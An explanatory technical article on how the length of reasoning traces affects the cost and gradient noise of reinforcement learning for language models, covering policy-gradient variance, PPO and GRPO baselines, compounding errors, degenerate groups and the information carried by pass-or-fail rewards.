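# How the length of reasoning traces affects the cost of reinforcement learning: short and long chains of thought

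## What is trained, and what counts as a short or a long reasoning trace

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Developers now train most strong models to write out their reasoning before they answer. This written reasoning is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and developers usually improve it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and a training algorithm changes the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 made this approach famous.

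Reasoning traces have grown much longer. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) limited each attempt in its reinforcement learning runs to 1,024 tokens, while *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to operate a computer terminal in episodes of up to 65,536 tokens. Longer traces make training more expensive because they take longer to generate. Length also changes how much the model learns from each attempt, which is harder to measure.

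### The training loop

Supervised training uses existing examples, whereas in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training data. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a cycle of generating, evaluating and updating.

1. The trainer draws a batch of prompts, for instance competition mathematics problems with known answers.
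2. The current model writes several complete attempts at each prompt. Each attempt, from prompt to final answer, is a *rollout*. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. A checker compares each final answer with the known one and returns a reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. This single score for the whole rollout is an *outcome reward*. A *process reward* scores intermediate steps as well, and needs some way of judging them.
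4. The algorithm converts each reward into an *advantage*: how far the reward exceeded the reward one would have expected beforehand.
5. An optimiser changes the weights so that the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less likely.
6. The new weights go back to the machines that generate text, and the next batch begins.

In their mathematics experiments, Wei and colleagues made 800 weight updates per run, using between 4 and 4,096 rollouts per update. They train their terminal agent with the same loop but a different checker. The model issues commands in an isolated computer, and hidden tests on the computer's final state determine the reward.

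Two settings in this loop matter a lot when traces are long. One is the *length cap*, the maximum number of tokens a rollout may use. A rollout that hits the cap before it reaches an answer normally gets no reward, however good its reasoning was. The other is whether generation and updating take turns or overlap. Overlap keeps the hardware busy, but the model's weights may have changed by the time a rollout reaches the optimiser. The number of weight updates between generating a rollout and training on it is the *policy lag*, and Wei and colleagues allowed up to four in their terminal runs.

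### One problem, two traces

Suppose a model can solve the same algebra problem in two ways. It can go straight to the answer in 500 tokens, or it can try a substitution, give up on it, check a special case, spot an arithmetic slip, start again and reach the same answer after 20,000 tokens. The trainer samples eight rollouts of the prompt, a group size that *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used in practice. The group totals 4,000 tokens if the traces are short and 160,000 if they are long, and the checker returns eight marks in either case.

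A long trace is wasteful on a problem that a short one reliably solves. Long traces are used because harder problems seem to need them, so length and difficulty tend to rise together in real training runs. Comparing short and long traces on the same problem separates the effect of length from that of difficulty.

### From a reward to a change in the weights

The trainer wants to raise the expected reward. The direction in which to move the weights is the *policy gradient* ("policy" being the reinforcement learning term for the model under training), and the basic estimate of it from a batch of rollouts is

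$$\hat g \;=\; \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\bigl(R_i - b(x_i)\bigr)\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\bigl(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t}\bigr).$$

The symbols are:

- $\theta$: the model's weights
- $\pi_\theta$: the model itself, as a probability distribution over the next token
- $B$: the batch size, meaning the total number of rollouts behind one update
- $x_i$: the prompt of rollout $i$
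- $y_{i,t}$: the $t$-th token of that rollout, with $y_{i,<t}$ standing for all the tokens before it
- $L_i$: the rollout's length in tokens
- $R_i$: its reward
- $b(x_i)$: the *baseline*, the reward expected for that prompt
- $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\cdot)$: the direction in weight space that makes a given token more likely

The bracket $R_i - b(x_i)$ is the advantage. The optimiser takes a small step along $\hat g$, and the loop goes round again.

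Lambert derives the formula in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The expected reward is a sum over every text the model could write, each weighted by its probability, and this sum is too large to compute. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and this identity turns the gradient of the sum into an average that we can estimate by sampling. The logarithm of a whole trace's probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which gives the inner sum. Length enters the formula here, because the 500-token solution contributes 500 terms and the 20,000-token one contributes 20,000. Within a rollout, one number multiplies all the terms, so the abandoned substitution gets the same weight as the step that solved the problem.

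Without a baseline, wrong rollouts contribute nothing to the gradient because their reward is 0, and every right rollout pushes up the probability of its tokens, even on a prompt the model already solves every time. Token probabilities always sum to one, so the expected value of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the next token is zero, and subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the token chosen leaves the expected gradient unchanged. A good baseline reduces the *gradient variance*, the expected squared distance between a sampled gradient and its mean. The standard baseline is the expected reward for the prompt, which *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives as the choice that minimises this variance. That holds only if a rollout's reward is uncorrelated with the squared size of its summed token gradients, which I would not count on when right and wrong rollouts differ a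 lot in length.

**Proximal policy optimisation (PPO)** estimates the baseline with a *critic*, a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, that reads an unfinished trace and predicts the final reward. Every token then gets its own advantage, computed using a parameter λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, a token's advantage is the actual final reward minus the critic's prediction just before that token. At λ = 0, it is the critic's prediction just after the token minus its prediction just before. Using a prediction in place of a reward that has not yet arrived is called *bootstrapping*, and values of λ in between blend the two methods. Bootstrapping usually lowers the variance, but it also lets the critic's errors affect the gradient. Trace length matters here too, because the actual reward enters a token's advantage with a weight of λ raised to the number of tokens still to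 come. With λ = 0.999, that weight is about 0.61 at the first token of the 500-token solution but about two billionths at the first token of the 20,000-token solution, where the advantage depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions. Wei and colleagues therefore adopted a rule from an earlier method, VAPO, that moves λ closer to 1 as the trace grows. This keeps the weight at the first token roughly constant (0.14 or 0.51 in their two lighter settings). PPO also limits how far one batch can change the model: once a token's probability has moved a set distance in the intended direction, the token stops contributing to the update.

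**GRPO.** *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation, which keeps that limit but drops the critic, because the critic takes extra memory and compute and is hard to train to be accurate at every token when only the last token gets a score. GRPO samples a group of G rollouts for one prompt. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of the eight algebra rollouts is right, the average is 0.125, and the successful rollout gets an advantage of about +2.65 while the seven failures get about −0.38 each. If four are right, the advantages are +1 and −1. As Lambert points out, dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail, and the variant Dr. GRPO leaves the division out for that reason. All the tokens of a rollout share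 one advantage, as in the basic formula. If all eight rollouts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, which is called a *degenerate group*. In training experiments, how the two algorithms compare as traces lengthen depends on the batch size.

### Where short ends and long begins

A workable convention is to call training with a cap of about 4,000 tokens or fewer the *short regime* and training with a cap of about 8,000 or more the *long regime*. Nothing special happens between these two numbers, but they separate the set-ups that researchers have used.

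*DeepSeekMath* is an early example of training with short traces, with a cap of 1,024 tokens. Wei and colleagues set the cap at 4,096 tokens for their mathematics runs, which trained the 3-billion-parameter base model Qwen2.5-3B to solve problems in a single reply. Many short-regime rollouts end well below the cap, after a few hundred tokens.

Training on long traces starts with distilled reasoning models, small models that have already learned to write long traces by imitating a larger one. Luo, Tan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model to make DeepScaleR, a mathematics model. They raised the cap twice, to 16,000 and then 24,000 tokens, and the model card of *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview* gives the starting cap as 8,000. The same card lists a cap of 16,000 and then 32,000 for a 14-billion-parameter coding model. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) used a 24,000-token budget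 for its main baseline, ordinary reinforcement learning on one long chain, and added an 8,000-token run to show the effect of scale. Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model at 16,000 and reported 32,000 as the longest output they could reliably use for standard reinforcement learning, given their practical constraints.

A cap sets the maximum length of a trace, and actual lengths vary below it. Wu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 work on problems from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament over repeated attempts, each starting from a summary of the last. Virtually every trace finished within 16,000 tokens. A cap of 8,000 would have left about a fifth of them unfinished, and a cap of 4,000 nearly half. So for a model of this kind, a short-regime cap would stop about half of the attempts before they reached an answer, and they would earn no reward.

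The terminal agent's limit of 65,536 tokens applies to the whole context, which includes command output as well as the text the model wrote. Only the model's own text counts towards the rollout length L. The *horizon* H is the number of decisions before the reward arrives, which equals L for a single-turn mathematics answer. For agents, the definition varies. Wei and colleagues treat each generated token as a decision, while Gholipour and colleagues count turns, of which the terminal runs averaged 26 to 30. The same run can therefore have a horizon of 30 under one definition and many thousands under the other.

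*Towards Reasoning Era*, a survey of the field by Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), separates short from long chains of thought by structure rather than token count. A short chain has a limited number of logical steps, each leading only to the next, and none recurs. A long chain may contain many more steps, branch into several lines of attack, and return to an earlier step to check or correct it. The two definitions usually agree, but a 3,000-token trace that backtracks twice is long by structure and short by token count, while a 10,000-token calculation that never branches or revisits a step is short by structure and long by token count.

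I classify traces as short or long by token count, since that is what experimenters set and report. Token count determines how much compute a rollout takes to generate and how many terms the gradient has. Structure matters more for interpreting the reward. In a linear trace with a correct answer, most steps were probably needed, but a 20,000-token trace with a correct answer may contain thousands of tokens of failed attempts, and those tokens are rewarded too. Structure usually changes with length, so comparing a model that produces 500-token traces with one that produces 20,000-token traces is rarely a comparison of length alone.

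### What length changes, and how anyone knows

When reasoning traces lengthen from 500 tokens to 20,000, the gradient gets noisier, because the estimate sums forty times as many random terms per rollout and, under standard assumptions, the upper bound on its variance rises in proportion. Compute rises at least fortyfold for the text alone, and each rollout takes more memory. The reward also becomes sparser, since eight pass-or-fail marks cover 160,000 tokens instead of 4,000. With a noisier gradient, each update needs more rollouts, and each rollout now takes more compute. Wu and colleagues give this as a reason not to simply keep raising the cap on length, since they say that longer responses make training take far more resources and work much less well.

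The evidence comes in several forms of unequal strength. Derivations hold only under their stated assumptions, which can differ from practice. For example, Wei and colleagues prove a limit on gradient variance for the basic estimator with rewards between 0 and 1. They note that it does not cover GRPO's group baseline, PPO's bootstrapped advantages, or the common practice of averaging over tokens when traces differ in length.

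Direct measurements freeze a model partway through training, compute its gradient repeatedly from fresh rollouts, and measure how much the results vary. They require no theory of how the noise behaves, but they take a lot of compute. Wei and colleagues made their most thorough measurements on simulated control tasks such as a swinging pendulum, using networks of a few thousand weights and about two million rollouts per reference gradient. That many rollouts would be infeasible for a language model with 20,000-token traces. Each measurement also covers only one point in training, and a less noisy gradient at update 1,000 does not guarantee a better model at the end.

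Training comparisons test the end result. Researchers train the same model several times, changing one thing, and compare test scores. I give these comparisons the most weight where they exist, but long traces make them rare and limit the number of runs in each. Wei and colleagues used roughly 21,000 H100 GPU-hours for their language-model experiments, yet they ran each terminal-agent setting only once, compared with three times for mathematics. The terminal-agent and mathematics experiments differ in model, task and number of turns as well as length, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of length, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge.

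Reports from large training runs are the closest evidence to how companies build these models, and often the only evidence on the longest traces. But developers change many things at once in these runs and seldom run controls. The smaller DeepScaleR run has the same problem. Its accuracy on a well-known competition rose with each increase in the length cap, but by then the model had also trained for longer, and Luo and colleagues reported no comparison run that stayed at 8,000 tokens for the same number of steps.

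## Theory: how gradient noise grows with length

Two runs of the same model on the same prompts give different estimates of the policy gradient because the tokens are sampled at random. Under fairly mild assumptions, the variance of the estimate grows in proportion to the number of sampled tokens in the trace.

### One random term per token

Take a single rollout of $L$ tokens with advantage $A$. Its contribution to the gradient is

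$$\hat g = A\,S, \qquad S=\sum_{t=1}^{L}s_t, \qquad s_t=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Statisticians call the vector $s_t$ the *score* of the $t$-th token, which here has nothing to do with marks or rewards. The variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of every pair, where covariance measures whether two terms tend to stray from their averages in the same direction. *COPC* (2026), a paper on training with slightly outdated rollouts, writes this out for whole responses without assuming that tokens are independent:

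$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g)=\sum_{t}\mathrm{Var}(A s_t)+2\sum_{t<j}\mathrm{Cov}(A s_t,A s_j).$$

The 500-token algebra solution has 500 variance terms and 124,750 pairs. The 20,000-token one has 20,000 variance terms and almost 200 million pairs. He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, ignore the pairs and assume that every token adds about the same variance $V$, which leaves

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g)\approx V\cdot L.$$

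Both simplifications need checking, starting with the pairs. If every pair had a positive covariance, the pairs would dominate the variance, which would grow with the square of the length. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, gives this as the worst case. Jang had suggested in a podcast that quadratic growth makes it noisier to treat each token as a separate action than to treat the whole answer as one. The erratum withdraws the comparison because, with a single reward at the end, the reward still to come is the same at every token, so the two treatments give the same estimator.

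For the scores alone, the pairs cancel exactly. Consider two tokens, the earlier one at position $j$ and the later one at $t$. Once we know the text before $t$, the score $s_j$ is a known vector, while $s_t$ averages to zero over the possible next tokens. (The same fact allows a baseline to leave the expected gradient unchanged.) Their inner product therefore averages to zero as well, and

$$\mathbb E\|S\|^2=\sum_{t}\mathbb E\|s_t\|^2.$$

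This holds even though each token depends heavily on the ones before it. $S$ behaves like a random walk, so forty times as many steps of the same average size give forty times the variance and about 6.3 times the typical distance from the origin.

The advantage $A$ depends on every token in the trace, so $A s_j$ and $A s_t$ can be correlated even though $s_j$ and $s_t$ are not. This happens if the tokens of successful traces tend to push the weights the same way. *Think, then Score* (2026), which trains a model to reason about generated videos before rating them, avoids this correlation by treating the advantage as independent of the scores $s_t$, and concludes that GRPO's variance grows at least in proportion to length. Taken literally, that assumption would rule out learning, because the mean of $S$ is zero and the mean of $A\,S$ would then be zero too. A weaker assumption, that the squared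 advantage is uncorrelated with the squared size of $S$, is enough for roughly linear growth.

The assumption of equal variance per token is cruder. A token that the model was almost certain to write has a score close to zero, because its probability can hardly increase. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) approximates the squared size of a score with $1-2p+\sum_v\pi_v^2$, which takes little compute. Here $p$ is the probability of the token the model picked, and the sum runs over the probabilities of all the tokens it could have picked. Averaged over the possible picks, this comes to $1-\sum_v\pi_v^2$, which is 0.5 when the model gives two tokens equal probability and about 0.02 when it favours one of them by 99 to 1. By this measure, some twenty-five near-certain tokens add as much noise as one even choice between two tokens. A 20,000-token trace that spends much of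 its length copying out equations may therefore be less than forty times as noisy as the short one. Li and colleagues also found that traces of equal length can have very different totals.

### A bound for rewards between 0 and 1

Wei and colleagues avoid the question of correlation by settling for an upper limit. They take the basic estimator without a baseline, $\hat g=r\,S$, with a total reward $r$ between 0 and 1. Since $r^2\le 1$, the squared length of $r\,S$ never exceeds that of $S$, whatever the relation between the reward and the tokens. Suppose also that the average squared score at each position is at most some constant $C$. Then, for a horizon of $H$ decisions,

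$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g)\;\le\;\mathbb E\|r\,S\|^2\;\le\;\mathbb E\|S\|^2\;\le\;C H.$$

So the quadratic worst case cannot occur with pass-or-fail rewards as long as $C$ does not grow with the horizon. The covariances may be positive, but together they cannot raise the variance above $CH$. This is an upper bound, so the true variance may grow more slowly. The bound also holds after subtracting a fixed baseline for each prompt from the reward, if the reward and baseline both lie between 0 and 1.

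Standard bounds in reinforcement learning grow with the cube of the horizon. They cover tasks that pay a reward at every step, such as a simulated robot that earns points for each moment of forward movement. If each step pays at most $r_{\max}$, the total can reach $H r_{\max}$, and squaring it puts a factor of $H^2$ in front of the $H$ that comes from summing the scores:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g)\le C\,r_{\max}^2H^3.$$

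Making the episode 40 times longer raises this bound by a factor of 64,000, but only by a factor of 40 with an outcome reward. A math answer earns at most one point whether it takes 500 tokens or 20,000, so the bound loses the two factors of $H$ that came from the accumulated reward.

Part of this contrast depends on how the reward is scaled, though. Dividing an accumulated reward by $H$ makes the bound linear again, and Wei and colleagues rescale the rewards in their control tasks in a similar way. But the division also shrinks the mean gradient by the same factor, so the noise relative to the mean gradient does not change.

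With step-by-step rewards, the trainer can also reduce gradient noise by crediting each token only with the rewards that come after it. This keeps the mean gradient the same because a token cannot affect earlier rewards. Li and colleagues estimate that it roughly halves the reward-related noise on average. It does not help when the only reward comes at the end, because there are no earlier rewards to leave out.

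### Noise relative to signal

A large mean gradient can tolerate more noise than a small one. The *noise scale* accounts for this by dividing the variance per rollout by the squared size of the mean gradient:

$$\nu=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat g)}{\|\mathbb E[\hat g]\|^2}\;\le\;\frac{CH}{\|g\|^2}-1,$$

where $g$ is the true policy gradient. The bound on the right grows linearly with the horizon only if $\|g\|$ stays above some floor that does not depend on $H$. If the true gradient shrinks as traces lengthen, the bound rises faster than linearly. In the control tasks of Wei and colleagues the gradient grew with the horizon instead, but nothing guarantees the same for language models.

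*h1* (2025) analyzes how well training can improve one step of a chain when the model earns the reward only if it gets every step right. As success becomes rarer, the gradient variance falls because most rollouts earn nothing and barely change the weights, but the squared mean gradient falls faster. The signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the number of rollouts times the chance of completing the whole chain, so halving that chance doubles the noise scale.

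The signal can also fade because training is going well. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, calculate the same ratio exactly for simple control systems with continuous actions. The ratio typically rises as the policy approaches its optimum, and it can grow exponentially with the horizon when the system is unstable. Only part of this should carry over to text. The gradient vanishes at an optimum for any model, but in their systems the scores also become very large as the policy becomes more certain of its actions, whereas a language model's scores tend towards zero, as the 99-to-1 example shows.

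### How large a batch a long trace needs

Averaging over $B$ independent rollouts divides the variance by $B$. What matters for training is mostly whether the averaged gradient points the right way, since common optimisers such as AdamW largely ignore its size. Wei and colleagues measure this by the cosine of the angle between the batch gradient $\hat g_B$ and the true gradient $g$, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Its expected value is approximately

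$$\mathbb E[\cos(\hat g_B,g)]\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

The numerator $c$ is the cosine between the mean of the estimator and the true gradient. It equals 1 for an unbiased estimator and falls below 1 if something changes the mean's direction, such as bootstrapping from a critic that makes systematic errors. The denominator comes from the length of the batch gradient. Random noise raises the mean squared length of the batch gradient to $1+\nu/B$ times the squared length of its mean, but leaves its average component along $g$ unchanged. The approximation is good when the length of the batch gradient varies little between batches.

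Suppose the 500-token solutions have a noise scale of 1,000 and the estimator has $c=1$. A batch of 1,000 rollouts then gives an expected cosine of $1/\sqrt 2$, or about 0.71. If the 20,000-token solutions have forty times the variance and the same mean gradient size, their noise scale is 40,000, and the same batch size gives about 0.16. Getting back to 0.71 takes 40,000 rollouts. Each is also forty times as long, so the batch contains 1,600 times as many tokens as the batch of short solutions.

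Larger batches cannot lift the cosine above $c$, so two estimators can trade places as the batch grows. Imagine a critic-based estimator with $c=0.8$ and a noise scale of 100, and a group-average estimator with $c=1$ and a noise scale of 1,000. Below a batch of 1,500 the critic's lower noise wins, and above it the group average's better aim does. The general formula for the crossover is

$$B^*=\frac{c_1^2\,\nu_2-c_2^2\,\nu_1}{c_2^2-c_1^2},$$

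with 1 for the critic and 2 for the group average. If traces grow until both noise scales are forty times as large, the crossover moves from 1,500 to 60,000. The theory therefore predicts that a critic stays useful up to larger batches when traces are long, provided that length does not spoil the critic's aim.

*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes that the $1/B$ rule needs independent samples, and that correlations between rollouts leave some variation that a larger batch does not remove. In GRPO, the rollouts of a group share a group average, so the group is the independent unit, and 1,000 rollouts in groups of eight amount to 125 independent samples. Wei and colleagues account for this in their definition of GRPO's noise scale. Without the division by the standard deviation, including each rollout in its own group average shrinks the mean gradient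 to seven-eighths of the true one for a group of eight, but does not change its direction.

Dividing each rollout's gradient by its length does not solve the problem when all rollouts have the same length, because it shrinks the noise and the mean by the same factor and so leaves the cosine unchanged.

### What a baseline removes

If the size of $S$ is unrelated to whether the answer is right, the noise with a baseline $b$ is proportional to the average of $(R-b)^2$, where $R$ is the reward. For a prompt that the model solves with probability $p$, that average is $p$ without a baseline and $p(1-p)$ with the best one. The best baseline therefore cuts the noise tenfold at $p=0.9$, from 0.9 to 0.09, but only by a tenth at $p=0.1$, from 0.1 to 0.09. Problems that need very long traces are often hard, so a per-prompt baseline tends to help least where the noise is worst. The baseline also does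 not remove the factor of $L$ from the summed scores.

Nor does a per-prompt baseline keep up with what happens inside a trace. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, analyse a single decision, given everything that came before it. They split the variance of that decision's gradient into two factors:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_t\mid\text{text so far})=\mathbb E\|s_t\|^2\cdot\mathrm{Var}(R-b).$$

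The first factor is the squared size of the score, which can be very large when the model picks an improbable token. The second is the uncertainty that remains about the final reward. The proof assumes that score and reward are uncorrelated, as *Think, then Score* does, with the same awkward consequence. It also assumes that $b$ is exactly the expected reward given the text so far. For any other baseline, the second factor has to be the average of $(R-b)^2$, because subtracting a fixed number from the reward doesn't change its variance.

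Their next result needs neither assumption. If $b^*$ is the best possible baseline at that point in the trace, using $b$ instead adds exactly

$$\mathbb E\|s_t\|^2\,(b-b^*)^2$$

to the variance. Return to the algebra problem, and say the model solves it half the time, so the group average is about 0.5. In one rollout it makes an arithmetic slip that it will probably not notice, and its chance of success drops to 0.05. The average of $(R-b)^2$ from then on is 0.25 with the group average as baseline, 0.0475 with the right baseline, and 0.05 with no baseline at all. After the slip, the group average is five times as noisy as doing nothing.

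In a long trace, the current chance of success has more room to drift from the group average. Jiang and colleagues found in a search task that this gap could widen as they allowed more turns. A reward between 0 and 1 never has a variance above 0.25, so their claim that the variance of the final reward can grow exponentially with the horizon does not apply to pass-or-fail training. A critic can track the drift because it makes a new prediction at every token. No baseline can remove the uncertainty from tokens the model has yet to write, so a sound step at token 300 will sometimes earn a zero because of a mistake at token 15,000.

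### A baseline for each token

Li and colleagues look for a baseline that varies along the trace without a critic. They start from an older result that the best single baseline for a prompt is an average of the rewards, weighted by the squared size of each rollout's summed score:

$$b^*(x)=\frac{\mathbb E\big[R\,\|S\|^2\big]}{\mathbb E\big[\|S\|^2\big]}.$$

Rollouts with large scores contribute most of the noise, so the baseline should sit closest to their rewards. The *optimal token baseline* applies the same idea at each position $t$, and weights each rollout by what its tokens have contributed so far:

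$$b_t=\frac{\mathbb E[R\,W_t]}{\mathbb E[W_t]},\qquad W_t=\sum_{j\le t}\|s_j\|^2.$$

In practice, the trainer computes both averages over the rollouts of one group, using the proxy for $\|s_j\|^2$ to avoid extra gradient calculations.

Suppose a group has two rollouts, one right and one wrong. At token 100, the right one has accumulated $W=10$ and the wrong one, whose token choices were less certain, $W=30$. The baseline is 0.25, so the advantages are +0.75 and −0.25 instead of the usual ±0.5. The weighted sum of squared advantages, a proxy for the noise, falls from 10 to 7.5. If both rollouts have reached $W=40$ by token 1,000, the baseline there is 0.5. Tokens in the same rollout can therefore get different advantages, even though the checker gave the rollout a single score.

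The derivation is less exact than the name implies. The exact optimum for a token involves the inner products of its score with the scores of all the other tokens, and calculating them would mean storing, for every token, a vector with one entry per model weight. Li and colleagues therefore assume that scores within a trace point in broadly similar directions. This assumption is hard to reconcile with a fact their own derivation uses, that the inner product of two tokens' scores averages exactly zero.

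They then assume that all rollouts of a prompt will contribute about equally from token $t$ onwards. Under that assumption, the right baseline is a blend of the weighted average and the plain group average, in which the weighted average's share equals the fraction of the total contribution accumulated by token $t$. At token 500 of a 20,000-token trace with evenly spread contributions, that share is 2.5 per cent. But the method uses the weighted average alone, so it departs furthest from the theory early in long traces.

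The training results support the method better than its derivation does. With an 8-billion-parameter model, a cap of 8,192 tokens and 16 rollouts per prompt, the method reached a peak of 30.3 per cent on the 2025 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, compared with 25.3 per cent for GRPO. When a 7-billion-parameter model could call Python over up to five turns, the method reached 28.1 per cent and GRPO 18.5 per cent. The single weighted baseline per prompt reached 30.1 per cent in the first setting but only 21.2 per cent in the second. These are the best scores from each run, so they don't show whether a run later collapsed. With the token baseline, 4 rollouts per prompt performed about as well as 32 and used roughly two-thirds fewer tokens.

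## Theory: how often a long trace earns a reward, and how much that reward tells

The noise calculations so far took the model's success rate as given. In practice, it usually falls as problems require longer traces. If it reaches zero, every reward is 0, and the rewards give no information about how to update the weights, even with a baseline or a larger batch.

### Compounding errors

Suppose a problem takes $n$ steps of reasoning, the model gets each step right with probability $q$, errors are independent, and one wrong step ruins the answer. The success rate is then

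$$p=q^n.$$

If a model gets each step right with probability $q=0.99$, a 10-step chain succeeds 90 per cent of the time, a 100-step chain 37 per cent and a 400-step chain 1.8 per cent. A step is a unit of reasoning, such as one line of algebra. At about fifty tokens a step, the 10-step chain is 500 tokens long and the 400-step chain 20,000. To succeed half the time, a model needs a per-step accuracy of 93.3 per cent over 10 steps, but 99.83 per cent over 400.

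This estimate is pessimistic for real traces. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis on the limits of language models, proves that the success rate cannot fall below $q^n$ if no step has an error rate above $1-q$, and that it equals $q^n$ when steps fail independently. Guo also calculates that, at a 5 per cent error rate per step, a chain can run for only two steps before the chance of a wrong answer passes 10 per cent. If the model drafts every step three times and keeps the majority version, the chain can run for about 13.

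A long trace that rechecks its own lines similarly uses extra tokens to become more reliable. In the 20,000-token algebra solution, neither the abandoned substitution nor the arithmetic slip made the answer wrong. The $n$ in the formula is therefore the number of steps that must all be right in the end, which can be far smaller than the number of steps in the trace. Extra tokens raise the success rate if the model uses them for checking, and lower it if they add more steps that must be right.

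### Groups with nothing to compare

If each of $G$ rollouts succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of a degenerate group, in which all the rewards are equal, is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

For groups of eight and steps that are 99 per cent reliable, this gives:

| Steps that must all be right | Success rate | Share of groups that are degenerate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 44.8% |
| 69 | 50% | 0.8% |
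| 100 | 37% | 2.6% |
| 298 | 5% | 66.3% |
| 400 | 1.8% | 86.5% |

Very easy and very hard prompts both produce degenerate groups, and the number of tokens wasted depends on the length of the rollouts. A degenerate group of eight 500-token rollouts wastes 4,000 tokens, while one of eight 20,000-token rollouts wastes 160,000. Gholipour and colleagues point out that such a group still uses its full generation budget. With 20,000-token rollouts and a success rate of 1.8 per cent, the trainer must generate about 1.2 million tokens on average to get one group that changes the model.

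When that group occurs, it contains exactly one success 94 per cent of the time. In those cases, the update for that prompt depends heavily on a single rollout, which gets an advantage of +2.65 whether the model reasoned its way to the answer or guessed it.

Larger groups are degenerate less often, but they don't produce more successes per token. With 39 rollouts per prompt, slightly fewer than half the groups are degenerate, and each group uses 780,000 tokens. A million tokens is enough for fifty rollouts, which produce 0.9 successes on average. Only a higher success rate or a shorter trace raises that average, which is why the curriculum in *h1* starts from short chains.

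When all eight traces fail, their advantages are exactly zero only if the baseline is computed from the group. With a fixed baseline of 0.018, each would get an advantage of −0.018. This would slightly penalize all 160,000 tokens without singling any out, so discarding that signal loses little.

### At most one bit per rollout

A group with both successes and failures still delivers little information for its size. The unit of information is the *bit*, the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. A pass-or-fail reward carries, on average,

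$$h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which peaks at 1 when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 37 per cent it is 0.95, and at 1.8 per cent it is 0.13. A success at 1.8 per cent is a surprise worth 5.8 bits, but 98 rollouts in 100 are failures worth about 0.03 bits each.

The text of the rollout adds nothing to this count because the model wrote it, so only the checker's mark provides information from outside. The gradient has billions of entries, but multiplying a long vector by a one-bit mark creates no new information about the right answer. The marks within a group also overlap. If a problem has one correct answer and eight rollouts end in eight different answers, at most one of them is right. That leaves nine possible outcomes, so the group carries at most $\log_2 9\approx 3.2$ bits, compared with the 8 bits that eight independent marks could carry.

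Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares this limit with *pre-training*, the earlier phase in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. In pre-training, the model learns from every token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already guess much of what comes next, so Ord estimates that it can gain about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training. As a check, Ord divides the capacity of GPT-4's weights, about 3×10¹³ bits, by its roughly 10¹³ training tokens and also gets 3 bits per token.

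The reward for a 10,000-token rollout gives at most one bit of information, or 0.0001 bits per token, which is 30,000 times less than the roughly 3 bits per token from pretraining. Ord guesses that agents working on the hardest tasks they can manage use about a million output tokens per attempt, which would put the gap in the millions. The effects of length and difficulty multiply. A 500-token rollout at a 50 per cent success rate yields 0.002 bits per token, while a 20,000-token rollout at 1.8 per cent yields about 300 times less. The extra length accounts for a factor of forty, and the lower success rate for a factor of nearly eight.

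Ord cautions that one bit is an upper limit, and that a higher limit does not guarantee that a model learns more. Graded rewards could raise the limit, and a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. Bits also differ in value, since whether an attempt succeeded always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment almost never does. The 3 bits probably also overstate what a model can learn from pre-training, because no amount of training could remove some of that uncertainty, such as which of two synonyms a stranger picked.

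Even so, Ord expects a gap this large to matter, mainly for breadth. The prediction is that reinforcement learning will produce deep skill in the tasks that laboratories train on, and fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared with GPT-3 and GPT-4. (In Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, an estimate of how performance grows with training compute rests on benchmark scores instead.)

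*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog essay, accepts Ord's arithmetic but disputes what it implies. Reinforcement learning often brings strong gains within as few as ten updates, which is basically impossible in pre-training. The proposed explanation is that the reward's few bits all concern success at the task itself, whereas most of the gradient from predicting text is irrelevant to the task and acts as noise. The essay still accepts one of the limits, that reinforcement learning can only move a model a short way and so needs a pre-trained model that already passes reasonably often.

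Training a model to imitate its own successful rollouts gives it no more outside information than reinforcement learning does, because the model wrote the rollouts and the checker's marks selected them. The bits-per-token view, properly applied, therefore gives no reason to expect imitation to work better. This weakens one of the essay's arguments against that view, which is that imitation works less well than reinforcement learning even though it computes a loss on every token.

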